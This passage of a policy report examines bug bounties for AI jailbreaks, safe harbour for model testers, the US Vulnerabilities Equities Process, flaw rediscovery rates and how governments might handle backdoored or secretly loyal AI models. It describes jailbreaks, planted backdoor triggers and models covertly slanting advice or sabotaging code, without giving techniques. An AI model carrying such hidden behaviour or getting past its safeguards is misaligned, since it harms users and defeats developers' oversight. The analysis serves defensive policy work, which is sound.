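The biology rewards are low for the work involved. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find, as it did in the public challenge, a $35,000 reward comes to about $9 an hour and a $50,000 reward to about $14. An expert who worked ten times as fast would average $95 to $135 an hour, but could still go months without pay. The bounties are therefore likely to attract very skilled people and those who would try to break the models anyway.

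### A jailbreak is harder to fix than a bug

Rethink Priorities predicted in 2023 that bounties would help AI safety less than they help computer security, because jailbreaks are harder to fix than faulty code. A programmer can usually stop an attack on ordinary software by rewriting the faulty code. A jailbreak exploits the way a model responds to language, so there may be no single fault to repair. Developers mostly respond by training the model or its classifiers to recognise the technique, but a variation may still work.

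Repairing an AI safeguard can make the product worse for honest customers, which a software patch rarely does. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, and got the model to identify several software flaws and write a demonstration attack for one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

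A classifier that wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, the rate Anthropic achieved with its newer system, refuses 500 in every million. If blocking a minor jailbreak would double that rate, the developer might reasonably choose not to block the jailbreak, and would then have paid for a report that it did not intend to act on fully.

A developer's claim to have fixed a jailbreak is also hard to check from outside. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), summarising an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, describes a researcher who, with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, found seven jailbreaks for large language models, two of which worked on Claude. He says that Anthropic marked his reports "resolved", that one technique later worked again with the same prompts, and that the company did not answer him. This is one person's account, but it suggests that bounty programmes should retest old jailbreaks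 whenever a developer releases a model or changes a safeguard.

### The price of a jailbreak

A company can often estimate the damage from a software flaw by the data or systems it exposes, but the harm from a jailbreak depends on what the model's answers add to what an attacker could learn elsewhere. Nobody can safely test a recipe for a biological weapon, so reviewers must judge it by its detail and apparent accuracy. A jailbreak can also make the model less competent. In Anthropic's tests, some jailbreaking methods cut Claude's score on a set of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%.

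Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on how much more the jailbreak lets attackers do than their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

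A jailbreak can lose nearly all its value as other tools gain the same abilities. Anthropic gives the example of a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, this would have been a severe jailbreak. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the rating would be zero. To set a reward, reviewers therefore have to know what rival models can do.

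The Amazon report shows how widely such judgements can differ. After learning of it, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic withdrew both from all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, saying that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration attack. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders could repeat the comparison.

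The episode also changes how much a report is worth to a developer. A jailbreak that a reviewer would rate as minor can still leave the company without its main product for weeks if officials consider it serious. A developer might pay far more than $35,000 to learn of such a jailbreak privately and fix it first.

### Secrecy and self-judgement

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need the company's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. The published terms make no exception for a jailbreak that Anthropic declines to pay for, so a researcher could earn nothing and still be unable to publish. The terms also include no exception for reports to a government agency, although the full agreement may contain one.

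In the disclosure condition, C, the cost of speaking to the company, includes giving up publication. Suppose a researcher expects a published jailbreak to bring $20,000 worth of reputation and future work, and sees a 50% chance of winning a $35,000 bounty. The bounty is worth $17,500 on average, so the researcher does better by staying out of the programme and publishing.

Publishing a jailbreak that a developer cannot fully block may help criminals for years, which is a good reason to keep the techniques themselves secret. Anthropic's draft scale accordingly treats a jailbreak as less dangerous when a trusted person has kept it confidential. The company has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so the government may still learn of those withheld from the public.

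That argument does not justify hiding how often the safeguards fail. A developer could publish the number of universal jailbreaks it has paid bounties for, how serious they were and how long each one worked, without helping anyone repeat them. Customers and regulators could then see whether the safeguards were improving. At present they have detailed results from the 2024 trial and the 2025 challenge, but not from the permanent biology programmes.

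From 2027, Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadline for serious bugs in ordinary software to 30 days, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). Other people can also rediscover jailbreaks, but the confidentiality terms of Anthropic's jailbreak bounty set no date when researchers may publish.

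Companies that offer these bounties decide for themselves what counts as success. Anthropic awards its biology bounties at its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI has the same freedom over partial awards. In June 2026 Anthropic rejected a researcher's public claim to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well be right, but a company has a reason to reject such a claim, because accepting it means paying for it, repairing the safeguard and perhaps explaining itself to the government.

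An independent judge would remove that conflict of interest. Rethink Priorities prefers a design in which an outside organisation defines dangerous behaviour in advance and pays up to $1 million to anyone who gets a public model to produce it. The organisers would publish every submission they considered safe to release.

Clear criteria matter as much as the judge's independence. In 2022 OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on ChatGPT's problematic answers, which drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credit. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that the contest had revealed no new kinds of failure, and mainly blamed OpenAI's setup. The biology bounties have a much clearer target, but they can't reveal dangers that aren't on the list of questions.

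### Safe harbour for independent testers

Researchers who want to publish their findings, or to study something other than biology, usually have to work outside the bounties and risk breaking the developer's terms of service. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that leading AI companies discourage safety research by forbidding much of it in their terms. Laboratories with connections to the companies can get permission, but thousands of other researchers may be unwilling to risk a lawsuit or a ban. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government required it. The proposal therefore calls on Congress to protect good-faith research by law and to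 expand a Defense Department bounty for AI security flaws so that it also covers unsafe model behaviour.

In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. HackerOne's legal chief told CyberScoop that this may not cover someone who studies a model's harmful answers without breaking into anything. HackerOne has since written a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if third parties sue them, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

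The developers' own promises are narrower. In the May 2026 rules of its security bounty, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but it alone decides who has done so. It asks researchers to test only in order to report flaws to Anthropic, and to tell nobody else until it gives written permission. The rules include no promise to keep a researcher's account open. A 2024 version of OpenAI's security terms went further in one respect, extending safe harbour to research on model behaviour even though OpenAI did not pay for such research.

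Companies have sound reasons for choosing who may test their models. A tester trying to extract weapons advice looks the same as a criminal doing so, and a tester who succeeds ends up with the dangerous answer. Anthropic also says it limited its 2025 round to invited researchers so it could give them prompt feedback. Open bounties for software have attracted many worthless automated reports, and experts who can check biological answers are scarcer than those who can check software reports.

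Public testing may add risk, although Klyman and colleagues argue that it does not, since foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. Rethink Priorities warns that testers might leak sensitive details or produce extremely harmful outputs, and recommends that organisers review every year whether public testing is still safe.

Whether testers need vetting depends on the access they receive. Anthropic gives vetted security professionals access to its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, and expanded that programme in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Such access would be valuable to a criminal, so it makes sense to check who gets it. A researcher with an ordinary account has the same access as any other customer, so a safe harbour could protect them without vetting if they report what they find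 promptly and keep dangerous answers private.

Vetting also lets a developer choose its critics. Testers who depend on the developer for access or paid work may hesitate to embarrass it, and unpaid testers have little whistleblower protection if it cuts them off. A legal safe harbour would give the public findings from testers the developer had not chosen.

### What the bounties leave out

Most of the compromises described at the start of this report fall outside these programmes. The table shows what the published terms offer for different kinds of evidence.

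| Evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak in biology | Up to $35,000 | Up to $50,000 |
| A software flaw that exposes company systems | Yes | Up to $172,000 |
| The trigger for a planted backdoor | Only if it also works as a universal biology jailbreak | Possibly, if it leads to demonstrable harm |
| Files or messages showing who planted a backdoor | No stated reward | No stated reward |
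| Proof that someone has stolen model weights | No stated reward | No stated reward |
| Proof of misconduct by staff | No stated reward | No stated reward |

An outsider who found a backdoor's trigger by chance would have the best chance of a reward from OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. It accepts reports of an AI agent taking harmful actions that its rules do not list, provided the harm is plausible and material. It also considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. A backdoor that made a coding agent sabotage one customer's software might qualify on either ground. A secret loyalty that subtly slanted the model's political advice probably would not, because the harm would be diffuse and hard to demonstrate.

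The security bounties pay people who find flaws that could let a thief steal model weights, but not people who learn that weights have already been stolen. Reports of flaws are valuable. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. But someone who saw a frontier model's weights for sale on a criminal forum would have no software flaw to report, and so nothing to submit. OpenAI's 2024 terms said it might, in "very limited cases", reward academic research related to the disclosure of model weights, which is different from a tip about a theft.

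Anthropic's security bounty excludes "compromises involving an insider". The rule is probably aimed at researchers who propose attacks that would need an employee's help, and it stops them from trying to recruit one. The programme therefore also offers nothing to a contractor who discovers that a colleague has been copying weights. Even if insiders could claim the largest of these bounties, $172,000, they would receive only about 4% of the $4 million that the engineer in the earlier example would need.

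A developer has good reason to fill some of these gaps itself, since it is usually the victim when someone plants a backdoor. Adding simple backdoor triggers to its existing bounty would cost little, because they are quick to check. But the company's leaders might control the bounty, so someone outside the company would have to receive and pay for evidence against them.

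## How governments decide whether to reveal flaws they have found

Evidence against the leaders of an AI company would probably end up with a government. But governments also hack into systems, and their spies can use the same flaws that criminals do. An agency that learns of a flaw can tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep it secret and use it. Since 2010 the United States has had a formal procedure for making this choice, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies.

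### The American process

The current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), applies to newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. It directs agencies to disclose them unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

An agency that finds a flaw sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which the National Security Agency (NSA) runs. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies. Those agencies then have five business days to say whether disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. If they can't agree, a review board votes. Its members include the CIA, the NSA and Cyber Command, which use flaws to attack, and the departments of Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and State, which have more to defend.

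If the board votes to disclose, the agency has seven business days to tell the maker. If it votes to withhold, it must reconsider every year until the flaw becomes public or someone fixes it. When officials learn that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting a withheld flaw, the board has one business day to decide again. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the board can also choose an option between full disclosure and secrecy, such as telling only selected organisations, limiting how agencies use the flaw, or alerting the maker by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain.

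The charter lists the questions that agencies should weigh. On defence, agencies ask how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a fix. On offence, they ask how valuable the flaw is, whether other methods would work as well, and whether disclosure would reveal an intelligence source. They also consider the government's relations with industry and other countries.

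Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that officials can answer the defensive questions well. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to gauge the risk from flaws in its own code, because it can't tell how many other companies have built that code into medical devices or bank machines.

Agencies can exempt from the board's review flaws they bought under a non-disclosure agreement and flaws a foreign government shared on condition of secrecy, but they must report how many they exempt. The exemption for purchases is hard to defend on grounds of risk. A seller usually wants such an agreement when it plans to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption removes from review some of the flaws that other people are most likely to know about. The practical argument for the exemptions is that without them, the seller or the ally might offer the flaw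 to someone else, and the Americans would never learn of it.

The charter also excludes flaws that outside researchers report in order to get them fixed quickly, so reporting a flaw to the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does not give the NSA a chance to argue for keeping it secret. If the maker does not respond, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* lets the agency publish the flaw 45 days after first trying to make contact, even if no fix exists.

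### What the government has disclosed

For years officials said they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed, but gave no counts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American spy agencies, published the first count in its one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, 29 of them new that year and 10 that the board had earlier voted to keep secret. The office does not know how many of them the makers fixed, because nobody collects that information.

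The document omits the number of flaws the government kept. If the government still disclosed 90% of new submissions, the 29 disclosures would mean that about 32 flaws were submitted and three withheld that year. At that rate, accumulating the 10 older flaws that the board released in 2023 would take more than three years. The stockpile could be much larger, because this count excludes exempt flaws and old ones that the board chose to keep again.

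Congress has written only the duty to report these figures into law. The rest is policy, which a president can change after notifying the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw secret unless they had a reason to disclose it. Agencies have ignored the rules before. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed its flaws, and did so internally.

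The process was still operating in September 2026, when *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argued that it needs to change because AI is finding so many flaws. The government does not appear to have published a count for any year after 2023.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an attack on a flaw in Microsoft Windows file-sharing software. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and that some officials had discussed whether it was too dangerous to keep.

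In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to release stolen NSA hacking tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later. In May, North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June, Russian military hackers built it into NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate. Flashpoint (2017), a security company, and Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) both present these events as background to the charter the government published that November.

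Commentators usually conclude that the NSA should have told Microsoft years earlier. Earlier disclosure would have helped mainly because users are slow to install fixes. WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released a fix and still infected hundreds of thousands of machines that lacked it. A fix in 2012 would have given users five years to update or replace their machines. But the NSA would have given up a tool that its staff reportedly found extremely productive, and no public evidence shows what the agency learned by using it.

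The Shadow Brokers obtained the flaw from the NSA, so an estimate of how often independent researchers find the same flaw would not have included the risk of theft. Theft can also expose a whole stockpile at once, rather than one flaw at a time as rediscovery does.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret does the public little harm if nobody else will ever find it, but if someone else probably will, secrecy leaves the public exposed in exchange for a short-lived advantage. The disclosure condition omits this harm because the government gains V, the value of silence, while hospitals and businesses suffer the damage. The board exists partly to make agencies take that damage into account.

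The lower of two well-known estimates comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the think tank RAND. They obtained about 200 attacks that a private group they called BUSBY had collected between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws others had since made public. About 5.7% were public after a year and fewer than 1% after 90 days. The attacks lasted 6.9 years on average, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

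In *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated that a much higher share of flaws, 15 to 20%, is discovered at least twice within a year. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in popular software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and Android, and looked for any that more than one person had reported.

The studies' results differ partly because they sampled different flaws. BUSBY built attacks that were meant to last, so it had reason to prefer obscure flaws. The flaws in the other study came from programs that thousands of people were searching, often with the same tools and in the hope of a bounty. A government's stockpile is probably more like BUSBY's.

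They also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart could see a rediscovery only when a flaw became public, so they would have missed a Russian agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret. According to Lawfare, this possibility worries critics of secrecy most. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to makers, which also exclude secret finds. Both methods may therefore undercount rediscoveries.

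If the yearly chance of rediscovery is a constant r, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 6% | 16% | 34% |
| 20% (top of Herr and colleagues' range) | 20% | 49% | 79% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 50% | 88% | 99% |

The yearly chance that a flaw becomes public may not stay constant. At a constant 5.7% a year, 56% of flaws would become public within 14 years, but CyberScoop reports that the RAND figure for the longest interval was only 40%. Flaws that are easy to find may become public first, leaving those that are harder to find.

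The choice of estimate can reverse the board's decision. Suppose a flaw yields intelligence worth $100 million a year, and an adversary who found it would do $1 billion of damage. If every rediscoverer were an adversary, the expected damage from secrecy would be $57 million a year at the lower rediscovery rate (5.7%) and $200 million at the higher one (20%). The expected damage would equal the value of the intelligence at a rate of 10%. Adding a 5% yearly chance that the flaw is stolen, as EternalBlue was, would bring even the lower estimate above 10%.

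### Whether AI has raised the rate

No one has repeated either study with data from 2026. The available evidence, which comes from software maintainers, suggests that rediscovery has become much more common for flaws that AI tools can find.

In April 2026, Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, that separate groups were reporting the same flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, within the few days it took to fix them. A developer at Red Hat, which sells Linux software, had seen the same thing. Three weeks later, Bagnall (2026) estimated in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

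These are impressions, and Bagnall gave no time period. If a third of the remaining flaws were rediscovered every 90 days, about 80% would be rediscovered within a year. That figure is too high for the best flaws a government holds, because it assumes that flaws not yet rediscovered are as easy to find as the rest.

An experiment helps to explain the duplicates. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models weaker than the most advanced ones could find flaws that AI had already discovered, when given the files that contained them. Across repeated runs, the models found most of the flaws, although no single run did. Four runs of one model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than one run, and dividing the runs among several models uncovered even more. An adversary can therefore make up for a weaker model by running it repeatedly. But the experiment supplied the right files, and locating them in a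 large program is much of the work.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of public records, found that 89,749 flaws entered the public catalogue between January and October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number of people credited with finding them rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and most of the credits went to people who had never received one before. Where researchers knew the age of the code, they reported severe flaws at least 10 years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. A spy agency would most want to keep long-lived flaws like these secret.

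Finding more flaws does not necessarily lead to more attacks. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports that in the first half of 2026, attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws found by AI than other flaws. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. None of these sources can count attacks that victims never notice.

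Even a harmless rediscovery weakens the case for secrecy. If the second finder is a researcher who reports the flaw, the maker will usually fix it within a few months and the agency will lose the use of it. A flaw that might once have been useful for seven years may now be useful for only one, so the agency gives up less by disclosing it.

Scarcity could instead make an agency fight harder to keep each working attack it has left. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that companies may use AI to remove flaws faster than governments can find them. If that happened, the board would hear stronger arguments for secrecy just as the risk of rediscovery was rising.

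FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026) describes Gold Eagle, a separate programme announced in July 2026, in which government and industry coordinate to find and fix flaws that AI has exposed. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Companies would have less reason to cooperate if they suspected the NSA could keep what they submitted.

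### China's rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make or supply network products to report any flaw in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The rule also forbids people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Researchers may report directly to the maker, and the state encourages them to tell the ministry too.

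Under the American process, the government decides whether to reveal flaws that it found or acquired, while the Chinese rule gives the state early notice of flaws that companies found, usually before a fix exists. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council in 2023 that the ministry's system shares reports with bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. A flaw could therefore be used in attacks for several weeks while a fix is being prepared.

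The rule also has a defensive purpose, because a ministry that hears about a flaw early can warn the operators of power stations and banks. But it gives a researcher's employer a reason to tell the state first. In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba found Log4Shell and told the software's maintainers. Chinese media reported that the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not reported the flaw promptly.

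Such a rule makes the American dilemma worse. If American officials believe that China's intelligence service receives most flaws that Chinese companies find, they should assume that an adversary is more likely to find the flaws they know about, and disclose more. But they may instead conclude that they need their own stockpile. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that AI-driven discovery is growing in both countries and calls for governments, makers and operators to coordinate disclosure internationally. That would be difficult while each country suspects the other of hoarding flaws.

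### A backdoor or a jailbreak instead of a software flaw

If American intelligence learns that a widely used model has a backdoor, the rediscovery rate matters much less than it does for an ordinary flaw, because whoever planted the backdoor already knows about it. The charter's one-day review for flaws that an adversary is exploiting would be a better starting point than the ordinary procedure, even if nobody has yet seen the backdoor in use.

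A universal jailbreak is more like a software flaw, since nobody planted it and the first finder may be the only one who knows about it for a while. Anthropic's 2025 challenge suggests that others would soon find it too. A government that kept a jailbreak secret for a year would have to expect criminals to discover it, and they could use it to get help with a biological weapon. An agency would also probably gain little from keeping it secret, unless an adversary relied on the same model.

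#### Who should decide

The charter does not mention AI models. A backdoor's trigger could plausibly count as a vulnerability in an information system, but a secret loyalty that slants a model's advice fits less obviously. Officials could settle this by stating that hidden behaviour in a model qualifies. The board would also need people who can judge such reports. The Commerce Department has a seat on the board, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models.

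Membership on the board would not solve the problem of a backdoor that serves someone in government. Every member works for the president, and civil liberties groups have complained since 2016 that nobody on the board represents the public. If a model were secretly loyal to a senior official, the board might be the wrong place for an honest analyst to take the evidence. Requiring such cases to go to the congressional intelligence committees too would give the analyst an alternative, but it would increase the risk of leaks.

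The exemptions would also need to be narrower. If an ally told Washington about a backdoor in an American model on condition that it be kept secret, the present rules would not require the board to consider the backdoor. The government could reasonably honour that condition for a flaw in a foreign phone, but doing so would be much harder to justify for a model that American hospitals and power companies use, even if refusing meant that the ally shared less next time.

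#### What fixing would mean

If an American company runs the model on its own servers, it can block the trigger or withdraw the model the same day. Blocking the trigger takes less work, but it leaves the hidden behaviour in place and may miss a second trigger. Removing the behaviour could require retraining on clean data, which takes much longer, and the company would also need to check any successor trained with the model's help. A yearly review is too slow for products that companies replace every few months.

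If a government finds a backdoor in a downloadable model from a rival country, nobody can force a repair, and the developer might be the culprit, so notifying it carries a risk. The government could warn the model's users, publish the trigger so that they could filter it out, or advise them to switch models. Any of these would alert whoever planted the backdoor that it had been found, and publishing the trigger would let anyone attack users who had missed the warning.

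An agency might want to keep such a backdoor to use against the rival's own citizens and companies. EternalBlue shows the danger of doing so, because Americans ran Windows too. The case for secrecy is strongest when hardly anyone outside the rival country uses the model. But the developer can release the model for free download at any time, and the agency would then have to reconsider within days.

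#### Protecting the informant

Governments mostly learn of software flaws through technical work. Tests rarely expose a secret loyalty in an AI system, however, so the first news of one is more likely to come from a person, perhaps a paid source. If three people know about the loyalty and one tells the FBI, a sudden recall of the system leaves each of the others with only two colleagues to suspect. The risk of being identified this way raises C in the disclosure condition for the next potential informant.

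The "indirect means" in the charter could help. Officials might ask the developer to audit a large batch of training data that includes the poisoned files, so that the discovery looks routine. This cover story is more believable than claiming that someone found the flaw by questioning the finished model, because Lamerton and Roger had more success checking training data than questioning models. The plan would work only if the people running the audit were not part of the plot.

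Arranging an audit takes time, during which customers go on using the compromised model. An agency that wants to keep a backdoor for itself could also claim to be protecting a source, and few outsiders could check the claim. A fixed deadline of perhaps 30 days would limit both problems. The agency would have that long to move the informant to safety or build a cover story, and would then have to tell the developer, or the users if the developer was a suspect. Some informants would refuse to speak on those terms, but others might be more willing, since a person who risks their safety to report a backdoor presumably wants it removed.

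## Payments, rewards and plea deals for attackers

Attackers usually know the most about an attack, and their friends or colleagues may know something too. A victim can pay attackers to keep quiet, a company or government can reward someone for identifying them, and prosecutors can offer an attacker a lighter punishment in return for help.

### Uber's payment to its hackers

On 14 November 2016 Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber, received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have copied the company's database. Two hackers had used stolen passwords to get into Uber's private code on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, and had found a key there to Uber's data storage at Amazon. They downloaded records on about 57 million users, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and demanded a six-figure sum.

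The FTC was already investigating Uber over a similar 2014 breach and had ordered it to describe any others. Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, had testified to the agency about Uber's security ten days earlier. His team shut the hackers out within hours, but he did not tell the FTC. Instead he arranged for Uber to pay them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme. In return they signed agreements promising never to reveal the hack and falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber later admitted in its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice that it had paid before it knew who the hackers were or had any assurance that they had deleted the data.

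Uber kept the breach secret for a year, until a new chief executive learned the truth in November 2017, dismissed Sullivan and disclosed it. The FTC withdrew from a nearly completed settlement and wrote a stricter one. Uber also paid the states $148 million, almost 1,500 times what it had paid the hackers, though it would probably have owed some of that even without the concealment.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. The judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026 (U.S. Supreme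 Court, *Order List*, 2026).

### Telling a bounty from hush money

During the appeal, one of the judges asked the prosecutor when a bounty turns into "unauthorized hush money". The prosecutor answered that Uber's programme had few firm rules and that the hackers had broken one by using an Amazon key to download data, Courthouse News reported. Uber's information security chief told a Senate committee in 2018 that the payment did not fit the programme, according to JOLT Digest.

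| | Uber's bounty rules in 2016 | The payment to the hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Report access to a server, and do not use an Amazon key to copy user data | The hackers used a key to copy records on 57 million users |
| Price | Uber sets it according to the severity of the flaw | The hackers demanded six figures |
| Secrecy | The finder may publish once Uber has fixed the flaw | The hackers may never reveal the hack |

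The FTC's *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc* distinguishes legitimate researchers, who identify a flaw and report it responsibly, from these attackers, who exploited it and took personal data. That distinction explains why the hackers were criminals, but not why Sullivan was. A demand for permanent secrecy is not enough to explain his guilt either, because Anthropic's biology bounty also bars researchers from publishing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it is fixed.

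The jury convicted Sullivan of hiding a felony and keeping it from the FTC, which was entitled to know, not simply of paying. If Uber had paid the same sum and told the FTC the same week, he would have been in a much stronger position, although paying extortionists can cause other legal trouble. An AI developer could avoid suspicion about its own bounty program by stating that its confidentiality terms never stop either side from speaking to a government agency.

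Sullivan argued that Uber's agreement with the hackers had authorised their access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit held that permission must exist at the time of access. Otherwise, hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and then insist that the company rewrite its bounty rules to authorise the theft. Honest researchers would suffer too, because a company that could grant permission retroactively could also withdraw it retroactively. The judges left open whether a bounty programme can authorise access in advance.

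In the disclosure condition, a victim can offer an attacker a reward (R), but only the authorities can lower the penalty that remains after confession (s). The hackers who breached Uber signed their agreements twice, first under false names and then under their real ones, and prosecutors still charged them.

Uber also got little for its money. It had to take the hackers' word that they had deleted the data. Sullivan knew the hackers were extorting other companies, and after the cover-up they broke into the training site Lynda.com and tried to ransom its data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*.

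If an AI developer paid a thief to delete stolen model weights, the thief could keep a copy and sell it later. Paying for a backdoor's trigger would be a better deal, because the developer could test the trigger at once, but the seller might withhold a second one. Either payment would also encourage other attackers by showing them that a developer will pay.

### Rewards for naming an attacker

Paying someone who knows the attacker avoids rewarding the attack. In November 2003 Microsoft, working with Interpol, the FBI and the US Secret Service, created a $5 million fund to reward information about people who release viruses and worms. About six months later, the Sasser worm began crashing Windows computers around the world.

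People in Germany who had heard of the fund approached Microsoft's investigators, offered information about the creator of the Sasser worm and asked whether they might qualify for a reward. Microsoft replied that it would consider paying up to $250,000 if their information led to an arrest and conviction. They told Microsoft and the German authorities what they knew, and investigators checked it against technical evidence. Microsoft (2004) announced that police had arrested a suspect within seven days of the worm's launch.

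The culprit, Sven Jaschan, confessed and received a suspended sentence and 30 hours of community service. Two informants shared the full $250,000 reward, according to Microsoft (2005). According to SC Media's *Microsoft rewards Sasser informants*, this was the fund's first payment in 20 months, although Microsoft had offered rewards in other cases.

This is unusually direct evidence that money can persuade witnesses to come forward, because the informants asked about the reward before they gave the information. However, the evidence comes from Microsoft, which ran the fund and also credited its own investigative techniques. The fund paid only people who had taken no part in the crime, which excluded accomplices, the witnesses most likely to know how an attack worked.

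Governments have since offered much larger sums. In July 2021 the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information on anyone who attacks American critical infrastructure on a foreign government's orders (Dissent, 2021, *Rewards for Justice*). The department has made similar offers against ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. It can offer up to $25 million for information about international crime, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. State Department combats cybercrime with million-dollar reward offers*.

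The table separates the one reward known to have led to a payment and a conviction from announcements of offers. The Hive figures come from VOA's *Reward Offer for Leaders of Hive Ransomware Crime Group*. Krebs on Security (2011) reported the offer over Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam.

| Target | Highest reward | What the information must lead to | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
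| Author of Sasser | $250,000 | Arrest and conviction | Conviction, with the full sum paid |
| Operators of Rustock | $250,000 | Arrest and conviction | Offer only |
| Hackers working for a foreign government | $10 million | Identification or location | Offer only |
| Leaders of the Hive ransomware gang | $10 million | Identification or location | Offer only |
| Other members of Hive | $5 million | Arrest or conviction | Offer only |

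A large reward does not guarantee an arrest. When a member of a conspiracy to use the Nefilim ransomware pleaded guilty, the U.S. Department of Justice said his alleged partner, Volodymyr Tymoshchuk, was still at large despite an $11 million reward.

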